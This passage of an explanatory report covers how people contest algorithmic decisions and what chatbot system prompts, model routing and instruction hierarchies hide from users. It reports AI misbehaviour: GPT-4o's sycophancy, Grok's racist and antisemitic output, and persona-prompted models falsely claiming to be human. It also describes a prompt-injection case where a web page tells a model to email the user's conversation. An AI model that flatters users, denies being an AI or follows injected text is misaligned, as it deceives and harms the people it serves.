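- Human oversight: the process was either fully automatic, or an employee checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence.
- Appeal: Kim either had no appeal, could object and send more information, or could ask a new person to decide again from the same information.
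- Stakes: the loan was for a house or for a holiday.

People rated the information as fairer when it included an explanation, and the procedure as fairer when it included either kind of appeal. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair they rated the procedure, and the data were about seven times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

The benefit of the appeal is smaller than it looks, though. The score for the procedure averages seven questions, one of which is whether the decision can be corrected, and the appeal had by far its largest effect on that question. People who had just read that Kim could appeal had little reason to say the decision couldn't be corrected. Two other questions come closer to what an appeal is for, and the average on these stayed negative whatever the bank offered. The table gives the ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3.

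| | No appeal | Object and add information | New decision by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a say in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim had influence over the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

The two experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to. Yurrita and colleagues showed that ratings of the procedure are associated with ratings of overall fairness, but they didn't directly test whether an appeal raised the overall rating, which is closer to what Vaccaro measured. Yurrita's participants also read only that an appeal existed and never learned whether Kim won.

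The finding on human oversight seems odd, because 75 of the 267 participants asked in their comments for more human involvement. They probably wanted a different kind of involvement. In the story, the employee checked quality and never met Kim, while 47 participants wanted Kim to be able to discuss the decision with someone. An unplanned analysis suggested that the employee made the process look slightly less consistent and more biased. Having an employee review doubtful cases out of sight may well make decisions more accurate, but it won't make the applicant feel more heard.

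### What would people ask for?

To look more closely at what people would do with a right to object, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had let out their homes to tourists. Each received a mock letter from their own city that accused them of renting illegally, warned of a fine of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. The letter also said that the city used AI to detect illegal rentals. The researchers based the scenario on a system that Amsterdam had designed to decide which reports of illegal rentals to investigate first, but had not put into use by January 2024.

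The participants then saw an information sheet listing the facts that had raised their risk score, with a number for each. The street code had added 3.87, and being reported anonymously had added 2.5. Everyone wanted to know why the system had picked them out, but they couldn't tell from the list. "Don't give me these numbers," said one, who wanted to know which requirement they had missed. A person facing a fine needs to know which rule the city thinks they broke and what proof it has.

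What participants would challenge depended on what they thought had happened. Someone who had broken the rules would accept the warning if the city could justify it. Someone with a licence that the city had overlooked would send it in. Some participants began to question the algorithm itself only when they imagined that they had never rented out the home, because it is hard to prove that something didn't happen.

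Participants who knew little about AI mostly didn't want to hear how the system worked, because they couldn't see what they would do with the information. Those who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to question the weights, the choice of data and the way the city had built the model. Publishing technical details therefore mainly helps people who already understand them. Many participants suggested that an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge could ask questions for them. Others, including one who looked forward to a "small nerdy rebellion", thought that people could challenge the system itself only as a group.

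The participants agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes wasn't their job, and a few wanted compensation for their time. One proposed that the city contact people to explain and discuss its suspicion before sending any warning, and that a reviewer who found a mistake stop the system from flagging the same person again. The participants had homes to let, and of the 21, five had a background in computer science and four in law. If they wanted help with a phone call to the council, people with less education and more to lose probably need it more.

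### Appealing with somebody's help

Karusala and colleagues studied such people for *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*. Near Chennai, in southern India, they talked to 20 villagers who were applying for the free land deed they needed before they could build a house. The villagers were Irula, an indigenous community with a long history of losing its land. Around Boston, they interviewed six people who had applied for or received housing assistance. They also spoke to charity workers, lawyers and officials in both places. Officials made all the decisions about deeds and housing assistance without algorithms.

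The researchers call what the helpers did "accompaniment", a term from Paul Farmer, a physician and anthropologist who worked on community health in Haiti and the United States. Farmer meant that health workers should stay with patients and help with whatever stands in the way of treatment, such as a lack of money. Helpers learn from the person they are helping instead of assuming that they know best, and they continue until that person says the work is finished, which may be long after the paperwork is complete.

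In the Indian villages, much of the work was making applications hard to ignore. Officials sometimes asked for bribes or said they had never received the form. The charity's coordinators, who came from Irula communities, told families to copy every application, and at each follow-up meeting they asked the official to sign and date the copy. If an official still didn't respond, they could file a request under India's freedom of information law to find out where the application was. They could also hand it to the head of the district on a Monday, when local officials had to be present. The researchers watched a coordinator do this, and the head of the district called the responsible officer over and told him to take care of it.

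When none of this worked, people protested together. The district had repeatedly refused widow's cards to one woman and several others whose husbands had disappeared, because they had no death certificates. They went as a group, the press took notice, and according to the charity's lawyer they got their cards at once.

The process in Boston was more orderly, with written notices and a right to appeal, but people still had trouble using it. Applicants generally had ten days to answer a letter from the housing authority, which sent everything by certified mail. One woman who had checked on her application regularly for about ten years found that her name was no longer on the list, and staff told her to reapply. Another applicant, an immigrant from El Salvador, won an appeal with a case manager's help but still didn't understand why the authority had turned her down. She said she wouldn't appeal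 again because she was grateful to be in the country and didn't want to bother anybody.

Her case is some evidence against the theory that people need an explanation to contest a decision. She won without understanding the reasons for the decision because someone else understood them, and winning didn't make her any more eager to appeal.

Lawyers also changed what an appeal was about. According to one of them, tenants who are about to lose their housing assistance tend to apologise and promise that it won't happen again. A lawyer would tell the authority that the tenant is in treatment for anxiety and depression and that a doctor will review the medication. This turns the same facts into a request for "reasonable accommodation", the adjustment for a disability that American law requires. Agencies aren't supposed to insist on the legal term, but another lawyer said that people who don't use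 it may not get help. (A hearing officer told the researchers that she decided on legal grounds and not on how people came across.)

A system that leaves the appeal to the individual therefore assumes a good deal. The notice has to arrive, the person has to dare to answer it, and they have to describe their situation in terms that the reviewer recognises. Karusala and colleagues suggest moving some of this work to the agency:

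- If an applicant's score is close to the threshold, the system could ask for more information before refusing.
- An application form could ask whether the person would like an advocate to contact them, and let them name someone to receive their letters.
- A refusal could list the defences that people commonly use, as well as the reasons for the decision.
- If staff may extend deadlines or make exceptions, the agency could say so without waiting for someone to ask.

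The Boston authority already tried something like the first idea. Before refusing anyone because of a criminal record, it sent them a letter inviting them to respond. Few people did, and a senior staff member wondered whether the letters had arrived. An early warning is more useful if someone checks that the person has understood it.

The researchers reached most applicants through charities, lawyers and case managers, so they met few people who had managed alone or given up. The interviews show what helpers do and make it very plausible that this matters, but the researchers didn't compare how often people won with and without help, so the study doesn't show how much. Help was scarce. Most legal organisations around Boston concentrated on people who were about to lose their homes, and fewer took on people whose applications had failed.

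### What a reversal rate shows

Social media users mostly appeal without such help. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* argues that most people with disabled accounts get little or no explanation and generally can't reach a human reviewer. The institute submitted it to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. The board sided with Meta on the account in question, but its *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* calls for platforms to let users give their reasons in writing when they appeal and to tell them whether AI played a part in the decision.

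Letting users explain their appeals in writing has drawbacks for the platform. The Trust & Safety Professional Association notes in *User Appeals* that free text can contain lies, threats, and information that the company is legally obliged to act on. But an appeal form without a free-text field can't collect the kind of facts that Boston's lawyers relied on.

Some users have more trouble with appeals than others. In interviews for *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok*, people who had lost their accounts, particularly transgender users and sex workers, described the appeals as opaque and unjust, and likened the algorithm to a cop, jury and judge. In design workshops for *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), participants from communities that had had problems with moderation asked for better communication,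 more compassion, and for people like themselves to be represented in the process.

Complaints like these come from people with bad experiences, so figures covering everyone would help. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive through their internal systems and how many decisions they reverse as a result. These numbers are easy to misread.

Suppose that a platform removes a million posts, users complain about 20,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 8,000 posts. The reversal rate is 40% of the disputed removals, but only 0.8% of all removals. If the platform was right to restore those posts, at least 0.8% of its removals were wrong, and the figure could be far higher, because nobody looked again at the other 980,000. People who are sure of their case are more likely to complain, so the removals they dispute are probably more likely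 than average to be wrong. But some people with a good case never notice the removal or see no point in objecting, so their cases don't appear in the complaint figures.

A low rate is just as ambiguous. If the platform restored only 5% of the disputed posts, its first decisions might have been mostly right, or its reviewers might have repeated the original mistakes. According to TSPA, platforms usually handle an appeal much like the first review, often with the same tools, partly to keep the two consistent. A reviewer who applies the same rule to the same post will tend to reach the same answer, even when the rule is flawed. A high rate at least shows that reviewers are willing to change the outcome.

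The reversal rate can also change when moderation stays the same. If a platform makes complaining easier, more people with weak cases will try, and the percentage of complaints that succeed will fall even as more people get their posts back. This makes it risky to rank platforms by reversal rate.

The independent bodies that settle disputes under the Act hear an even narrower selection of cases, often from people who have already lost once and persisted. Platforms don't have to accept these bodies' rulings, so a user who wins may not get the post back. The best check on a platform's accuracy would be for outsiders to review a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody disputed.

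### Forty-three disputes over AI

People whose appeals fail, or who have no way to appeal, can sue, strike or go to the press. Yulu Pi and colleagues studied 43 such disputes for *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, using news reports, court documents and official statements. They included only cases in which identifiable people made demands of an identifiable institution.

Research has identified four kinds of challengers. Individuals usually complain or sue after they have lost something. Public-interest groups support them, or act for a wider public when the harm is spread thinly. Unions, professional bodies and groups of employees often object before any harm has happened. Regulators are a surprising fourth group because they normally hold power over others, but a company can ignore their demands.

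Institutions responded in six ways, and often used several at once.

| Response | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada told a tribunal that its chatbot, which had misled a customer about a fare, was a separate legal entity | The tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer |
| Deny or play down the harm | An executive of an American eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot's harmful advice | The charity withdrew the chatbot once others had confirmed the problem |
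| Restrict ways to challenge | Arkansas argued that people whose home-care hours an algorithm had cut couldn't sue until they had used the state's own procedures | The courts rejected the argument, and the state later replaced the algorithm |
| Defend the algorithm | Detroit's police chief blamed a wrongful arrest on poor investigation, not on the facial recognition behind it | A judge dismissed much of the lawsuit, but the department changed its policies |
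| Keep things secret | Non-disclosure agreements stopped officials in Peculiar, Missouri, from telling residents about a planned data centre | Residents campaigned, and the town stopped allowing data centres |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon disputed a €32 million French fine for its monitoring of warehouse workers and carried on in the meantime | Unresolved |

Pi and colleagues attribute the outcomes to five factors: how concrete the harm is and how clearly it can be traced to someone, how broad and visible the coalition is, what the institution would lose by giving way, whether anyone can enforce a ruling, and how the challengers frame the problem. Strength in one factor doesn't make up for the lack of another.

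In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract. Since 2021 hundreds of employees have protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Its terms keep Google from withdrawing its services, and the protests haven't ended it.

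Enforcement made a similar difference in two disputes over data. Authors sued the AI company Anthropic in the United States for training its models on pirated books, and Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion and destroy the datasets. Four EU countries fined Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of people from the web for facial recognition, a total of €95.7 million between 2022 and 2024. Clearview has largely avoided paying, arguing that it has no presence in Europe and falls outside the authorities' jurisdiction.

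The decisive factor changed during the longest dispute, in Idaho. In 2012, people with disabilities sued over the formula that set the Medicaid budgets for their care. Idaho called the formula a trade secret, so the plaintiffs couldn't attack the calculation itself. They argued instead that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts, and they won. In a 2017 settlement, Idaho agreed to replace the formula and improve appeals. It still hadn't done so by March 2025, when a court held the state's health department in contempt and appointed an official to supervise it. The work remained unfinished in 2026. Pi and colleagues conclude that challengers should plan for enforcement as a separate stage, because winning doesn't bring about the change by itself.

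A successful challenge may also not last. San Francisco banned city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. A 2024 lawsuit alleged that the police had evaded the ban, and that same year voters weakened the city's oversight of police surveillance tools.

Institutions dropped the disputed system, or the disputed part of it, in 16 of the 43 cases, by the researchers' coding. The people affected got compensation or had their earlier position restored in only seven. Thirteen disputes ended in the year they began, but three of those were campaigns that the other side more or less ignored. At least 16 were still ongoing in 2026.

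These figures don't show how often challenges succeed. One of the two academic collections Pi and colleagues drew on covered institutions that had stopped using an algorithm, so the sample probably overrepresents successful challenges. It also leaves out everyone whose complaint never reached a newspaper or a court. The comparison between 16 and seven is more informative because it suggests that even successful, well-publicised disputes often don't repair the original harm.

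### The exam grades of 2020

British students were among the people who did get a decision reversed. In 2020 the government cancelled A-levels, the exams on which most university places depend, because of the pandemic. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, asked teachers to predict each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. For most classes, its algorithm then ignored the predictions and used the ranking to assign grades from a distribution based largely on the school's results in earlier years. A very good student could get a lower grade than predicted because earlier students at the school had done poorly. Very small classes, which are more common in private schools, kept the grades their teachers had predicted.

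The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' grades, and state schools suffered most. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the results "robust" and "dependable". Students protested, and lawyers threatened to take the government to court. Within days the government dropped the algorithm and went back to the teachers' grades. Key officials resigned, and Parliament held an inquiry.

Most of the factors that Pi and colleagues identify favoured the students. The harm was concrete, and it reached students across the country on the same morning, so they could see at once that they weren't alone. Everyone knew who was responsible. Giving way was also cheap, since Ofqual already had the teachers' grades on file. (OpenAI was similarly placed in 2025, when it brought back the GPT-4o model after users protested at its removal.)

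No student had to prove that their own grade was wrong, because the government changed everybody's, including those of students who had never complained. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, people won their appeals one at a time and the scheme carried on. A general remedy, however, doesn't separate good decisions from bad ones. Ofqual had adjusted teachers' predictions because they were generous compared with earlier years' results, so some students probably ended up with a better grade than they would have earned in an exam.

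Few people who face an algorithm's decision are in the students' position. A fraud model flags benefit claimants on different days and in different towns, and a claimant may first notice when a payment doesn't arrive. Claimants have no easy way to find each other, and the department has no second set of decisions on file to use instead.

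## What do generative AI interfaces hide from their users?

Students graded by an algorithm in 2020 could see their grades, and a benefit claimant eventually notices a missing payment. People who use generative AI, which produces text or images on request, usually see only their own question and the answer. In between, the company running the system adds instructions, picks a model and may look up information. The parts of this process that users don't see are the system's hidden configuration.

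### From the question to the answer

Suppose a parent asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, "How much ibuprofen can I give my daughter?" Claude's apps put a system prompt, a text that steers a language model throughout a conversation, ahead of the question. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the version of 9 November, which is several thousand words long. A few lines cover children's medicines. If the parent has mentioned neither the child's age nor her weight, the model should ask for both. With web search off, it shouldn't give a dose from memory, and should refer the parent to the chart on the label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. With search on, it should find the product's label and report the dose printed there.

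The rule is sensible because a small dosing error can harm an infant, but a parent who isn't given a dose can't tell why. The model might lack the information, Anthropic might have instructed it not to give a dose, or the answer might have depended on whether search was turned on.

The system prompt is only one of the things that shape the answer. The table lists the main ones, roughly as they work in Claude and ChatGPT.

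| What shapes the answer | Who sets it | Can the user see it? | Can the user change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | The user, but the provider may send a message to a different model | Sometimes, by asking | Partly |
| Provider's system prompt | The company that runs the chatbot | Only if the company publishes it | No |
| Deployer's instructions | A business that builds its own product on the model | Rarely | No |
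| Custom instructions and style | The user | Yes | Yes |
| Stored memory | Software, from earlier chats | Depends on the product | By switching it off |
| Retrieved text | Software that fetches web pages or files | Partly | By switching search off |
| Reasoning effort | The user picks a level, and the provider decides what the level means | The level only | The level only |
| Filters and reminders | The provider | Only when they cause a visible refusal | No |

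Model routing is the provider's automatic choice of which model answers a message. Anthropic has Opus 5 answer some questions that users send to its more capable Fable models, to prevent misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. It said at launch that this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes affect harmless requests. The prompt includes a warning that users may find this confusing and an explanation to give if they ask.

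ChatGPT also switches models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In 2025 OpenAI began moving conversations that showed signs of acute distress to models it thought would handle them better. ChatGPT names the active model only if users ask. In March 2026 OpenAI made a smaller model the fallback for paying customers who had used up their allowance of a larger one. The smaller model didn't appear in the model menu.

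ChatGPT users can choose between named levels of reasoning effort, which is how long a model works on a problem before it answers. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two levels because it had seen that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened a third, "Extended", by mistake, so people who had chosen that level got less thinking time under the same label until OpenAI restored it on 4 February. This resembles the Facebook feeds that switched back from newest-first without notice, though OpenAI did later explain its mistake.

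Users may also misjudge how much of their own conversation the model still has. OpenAI (2025) acknowledges in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, that ChatGPT drops part of a conversation when it gets too long and users may not know which part. A parent who mentioned a child's kidney condition several hours earlier might assume the model was still taking it into account. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI shows users at most a summary of this text, partly because it may contain content that breaks the company's rules and partly for competitive reasons.

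Filters can add text as well as block it. When an automated classifier detects a possible problem, Anthropic may send Claude a reminder or warning. In long conversations, Anthropic adds a reminder of Claude's instructions to the end of the user's own message.

### Whose instructions win

With so many sources of instructions, some will conflict. OpenAI handles this with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by where they come from. In the Model Spec of October 2025, the order from highest to lowest is:

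1. Root: rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override in a conversation. Most are prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make biological weapons.
2. System: OpenAI's other rules, which it can vary between products or by the user's age.
3. Developer: instructions from a business that builds on the model.
4. User: what the person using it asks for.
5. Guideline: defaults that the model can drop on a hint. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing.
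6. No authority: web pages, files, quoted text and the model's own earlier replies.

A higher-priority instruction overrides a lower one, and between instructions of equal priority, the later one applies. If a developer has told the model to use only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles, the user gets kilometres. The model should mention that it can't answer in miles, because silently changing the units could mislead the user.

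The bottom rank is meant to protect users from prompt injection. For example, a web page that the model reads while answering a question may contain text telling it to email the user's conversation to a stranger. Under the hierarchy, the model should treat that text as information about the page, not as a command.

Instructions that outrank the user's can work against the user. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a company instructs its customer-service assistant not to give refunds and to use empathetic language when explaining this to customers. The company allows the assistant to share only the first instruction. A customer who asks will learn that the assistant can't give refunds, but not that the company told it to sound empathetic. Under the Model Spec, models should also neither confirm nor deny that confidential instructions exist.

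OpenAI gives developers this freedom because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules will be less competitive. That may be right about rules that customers run into, such as a refusal to discuss refunds, but it is less convincing for rules they can't detect, which give them no reason to switch to a competitor. Developers may not know all the rules either, since OpenAI can insert its own system messages that they don't see.

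The hierarchy also describes what OpenAI wants, and the company admits that its models don't yet fully behave that way.

### What system prompts contain

In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) analysed 1,309 system prompts they had collected by July 2025. Only 32 came from official sources (Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft's templates and the US Veterans' Administration). Another 1,107 were for chatbots that people customised for one purpose, such as teaching German to beginners. The other 170 were for general products and tools, and came from popular public collections of open-source and leaked prompts.

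The researchers sorted 41 prompts by hand, then ran a language-model-based clustering tool on the whole set and settled on seven topics. The table pairs each topic with an instruction from the Claude Opus 5 prompt of November 2026.

| Topic | Example from Claude's prompt |
|---|---|
| Role and identity | The model is Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic |
| Capabilities and specialist knowledge | Its reliable knowledge ends in May 2026 |
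| Communication style | Avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly", and ask no more than one question per response |
| Compliance, safety and security | Don't give technical details that would help someone build a weapon |
| Deployment and operation | Users can switch features such as web search and memory on or off |
| Values and principles | Treat politicians of every party in the same way |
| Response quality | Keep answers focused, and summarise unless the user asks for depth |

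All seven topics appeared in both general-purpose and single-purpose prompts. A larger share of the text in single-purpose prompts described who the chatbot is supposed to be, while general-purpose prompts more often included technical details such as which tools the chatbot could use. Among the companies' official prompts, Anthropic's were by far the longest, averaging about 11,700 characters, compared with about 3,200 for xAI's.

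The sample covers only what people publish or leak, which may differ from what companies keep private, and 85% of it is single-purpose chatbots. Counting topics doesn't measure how much each instruction matters, because a few words such as "be harmless" may have more effect than a page of formatting advice, as Neumann and colleagues point out.

Instructions about style and values affect nearly every answer, though those about style may look trivial beside those about weapons. Claude's prompt, for example, requires the model to end persuasive writing on a political position with opposing views or disputes over the evidence, even when it agrees with the position. Users who don't know this may think the model added them because their argument was weak.

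### When the configuration changes

A company can change a system prompt by editing text, which is faster than retraining a model. Neumann and colleagues found that Anthropic at first allowed Claude to write fiction with sexual or violent themes, with some limits, but prohibited graphic examples within months.

Simon Willison, a software developer who tracks system prompts, compared the published prompts for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). The newer prompt has a long new section that forbids the model to reproduce lyrics or draw well-known characters. News had broken only days earlier that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence. Under the new prompt, a parent who wanted a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog would get a different animal.

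On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update unintentionally made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the model validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company knew that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day.

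OpenAI traced the problem mainly to training. It trains models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own, but the company thinks together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

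YouTube's "Not interested" button is meant to change one person's recommendations, whereas OpenAI used thumbs-up clicks to train a model for everybody. Someone who clicked thumbs-up on a flattering answer may have helped make the model more flattering to other people.

OpenAI's tests didn't catch the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users could notice it only from the model's answers.

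Reading the system prompt would have helped users only a little. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes an instruction in the old prompt to adapt to the user's tone, and an OpenAI employee who said that the launch prompt had had unintended effects. But in its longer account, OpenAI attributes the behavior mostly to reward signals, which no prompt would reveal. The published rules would have misled users, because the Model Spec had a whole section against sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025).

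In May 2025, a change to its system prompt led Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to tell users that its creators had instructed it to accept the racist conspiracy theory of "white genocide" as real. xAI apologised and blamed an employee's unauthorised edit. It then began to publish Grok's prompts, according to *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

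Two months later Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts, and xAI again blamed instructions in the prompt. Because the company now published its prompts, Neumann and colleagues could follow some of its edits to the feature that answers questions on X:

- On 9 July xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.
- On 12 July it added a similar one, allowing politically incorrect answers on the same condition.
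- On 15 July it deleted a line about dry humour that also said vulgarity was fine.
- The same day it added a rule that Grok's answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

The last edit responded to odd behavior in the new Grok 4 model. In a statement that Willison quotes, xAI explained that when users asked the model what it thought, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. Users who asked for Grok's opinion might therefore have received something close to its owner's opinion.

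The edits show what xAI tried, but not how much each one changed Grok's answers, because nobody outside the company compared the versions under controlled conditions. Willison found that the published prompts lacked the line xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts, which told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. He suggested that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it puts it into use.

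### When the prompt supplies a persona

A system prompt can also affect whether people find out that they are talking to software. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) tested this for the UK government's AI Security Institute in *Disclosure by Design*. They asked six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3, 20 versions of a question such as "Are you a human?" They ran each model under 35 system prompts of four types and repeated every combination ten times, for 7,000 tests per model. A response counted as disclosure only if it clearly stated that the speaker was AI.

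| What the system prompt asked for | How often models disclosed that they were AI, in text |
|---|---|
| A helpful assistant | Almost always, except for one model |
| A character, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane | Less than half the time for most models |
| A character, with an order never to break from it | Less often still |
| A character, with an order never to say it is AI | Less than 1.5% of the time for every model |

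The exception in the first row was EVI, another voice model, from the company Hume. Under the persona prompts, some answers were evasive and others were false, such as a claim to be Marcus, "just a regular guy".

The second row is more worrying than the last because a company that gives its assistant a name and an age may only want it to sound friendly, while a fraudster who forbids disclosure intends to deceive. When the prompt forbade disclosure, adding an instruction at the start to always disclose still left the disclosure rate below 25%. Both instructions were in the same system prompt, so a hierarchy based on who wrote a message couldn't determine which should take priority.

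The tests used single questions in English, and another model graded the answers, although the researchers checked a sample by hand. The tests didn't include Claude, Gemini or Grok, and several of the models are now old. The results therefore show that a short hidden instruction can stop a chatbot from admitting it is an AI, but not how often today's leading chatbots would claim to be human.

Gausen and colleagues want developers to build disclosure into the model, so that it applies whatever instructions the deployer writes. A model could still play Jane, but would have to disclose that it was an AI if someone sincerely asked whether Jane was human. This would leave role-play largely intact but wouldn't help people who never think to ask. Victims of scams that clone a relative's voice, for instance, may suspect nothing.

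### The case for secrecy

Companies have several reasons to keep prompts private, most obviously to prevent misuse, since people who know the exact wording of a safety rule can look for gaps in it. OpenAI adds that a detailed policy on dangerous information may contain some of that information. This is a good reason to withhold particular passages, but a weak one to withhold the whole prompt. Anthropic's published prompt, for example, forbids help with weapons without including technical details that would help someone build one.

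Secrecy is also a fairly weak defence. Neumann and colleagues drew on public collections of prompts that tens of thousands of people had bookmarked, so not publishing a prompt mainly hides it from users who aren't looking for it.

A second worry is prompt injection. An attacker who has read the real instructions might find it easier to write a web page that imitates or undermines them. The instruction hierarchy is meant to stop such attacks whether or not the attacker has seen the prompt, but models don't follow it perfectly, so secrecy may add some protection. A company that relied on secrecy, though, would be exposed as soon as the text leaked.

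Trade secrecy is another reason to hide prompts, since a good prompt takes work to write and a rival can copy it in seconds. OpenAI compares a prompt to a customer-service training manual, which a company wouldn't show to customers. By contrast, an xAI employee said the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. Anthropic has published prompts since August 2024, which suggests that it considers the commercial cost acceptable.

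The manual analogy also doesn't justify OpenAI asking its models not to confirm that confidential instructions exist. A shop can keep its manual private and still admit that it has one. Refusing to confirm this protects little that a rival could use, and it keeps customers from knowing that there is something to ask about.

Regulators offer a compromise similar to the one the EU's Court of Justice offered for credit scores. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the safety chapter must include the system prompt in a report on the model to the EU's AI Office. An official could then check whether a company's prompt matched its promises, but the parent asking about ibuprofen would still not see the prompt.

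### What four companies disclose

The table shows what users of the four best-known chatbots can read. The evidence on Gemini and Grok is from November 2025, so Google or xAI may have changed its practice since.

| Chatbot | What the company publishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | The Model Spec, updated in August 2026, and notes on changes to models | The system prompt |
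| Claude (Anthropic) | Dated versions of a core prompt for each model | Prompts for other chats, including those with web search on |
| Gemini (Google) | No system prompts | The system prompt |
| Grok (xAI) | Prompts for its website, its app on X and some other uses | Any change that xAI hasn't posted |

After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes, and its notes now include small ones. In March 2026, it reported cutting down on teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". In January, it announced that it had changed the prompt behind GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make the model more conversational. The note described the intended effect but didn't give the new wording, so users learn that something changed and roughly why, but can't check that description against the prompt itself.

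Anthropic discloses the most detail about its prompts, but less than it first appears to. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for each current model, the one used in some chats with web search off. The parent who switches on web search to get a dose therefore moves from a published prompt to an unpublished one. Willison also found that Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending conversations that weren't in the published prompt. Its output attributed them to extra blocks of text for tools and memory. A model's account of its own instructions isn't reliable evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's explanation.

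The company doesn't publish the prompt for Claude Code either. In July 2026 it announced that it had cut 80% of that prompt because its newest models worked better with fewer instructions, The Decoder reports. Customers couldn't see which rules it had removed.

Sources disagree about whether xAI publishes Grok's prompts. The Future of Life Institute credited xAI with regularly releasing their full text, but in April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. Willison may have been applying a stricter standard after the missing line in July 2025, or xAI may have fallen behind in publishing its prompts.

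### Why an answer is harder to contest than a refused loan

Ines, the rejected loan applicant, knows that the lender turned her down, but a chatbot user often has no particular decision to dispute. For example, Claude's prompt includes an instruction to describe a politician's record, and leave out the arguments of critics and supporters, when someone asks who the politician is. The rule is defensible, but the answer looks ordinary and the user gets no notice of what it omits.

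Users also have nothing to compare the answer with. FeedVis could show people the posts Facebook had left out of their feeds, because their friends had already written those posts. But a chatbot's answer under a different prompt doesn't exist until someone generates it. Asking again doesn't help much, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Gausen and colleagues ran every test ten times for this reason. If the parent gets a dose on Tuesday and only a referral to the pharmacist on Wednesday, the cause could be chance, a new prompt, a different model or something stored in memory.

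The provider can easily make the comparison. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions. Outsiders can try through an API, which developers use to connect their own software to a model. Anthropic's published chat prompts, for example, don't apply there. But this gives only a rough idea of what the chat product would do, and xAI adds its own text to some models even in the API.

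The legal rights that help Ines mostly don't apply to the parent, because an answer about ibuprofen is unlikely to count as a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. If a lender used a language model to turn down applicants, the law would apply to the lender's decision, and the hidden prompt would be part of how the lender made it. The lender might not be able to explain the decision fully, because the model's provider could have added instructions the lender had never seen.

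Claude's prompt does mention one way to object. If a user seems unhappy with a refusal, the model can suggest the thumbs-down button, which sends feedback to Anthropic. This isn't an appeal, and the user doesn't get a new answer from it. Refusals and rerouted messages would be the easiest places for providers to improve, because each happens at a definite moment and for a reason the company has already written down. The Digital Services Act requires platforms that remove a post to tell the user why. A chatbot provider could attach a similar notice when it sends a question to a different model, though a notice for a change of tone would be much harder to write.

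## Do users want to see and change the hidden configuration, and does it help?

A notice that a different model answered a question is useful only to people who want to know and can act on it. One survey has asked users what they want to know about system prompts. In a few other studies, researchers showed people part of a chatbot's configuration, or let them change it, and recorded what happened.

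### What 109 people said they wanted

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 English-speaking people. They explained system prompts, showed real examples from Anthropic and xAI, and asked whether people wanted to see or change such instructions. About 68% definitely wanted some transparency, 21% wanted it in certain situations, and 11% wanted none. Those who wanted it in certain situations mentioned medical, legal and financial advice, and refusals of harmless requests.

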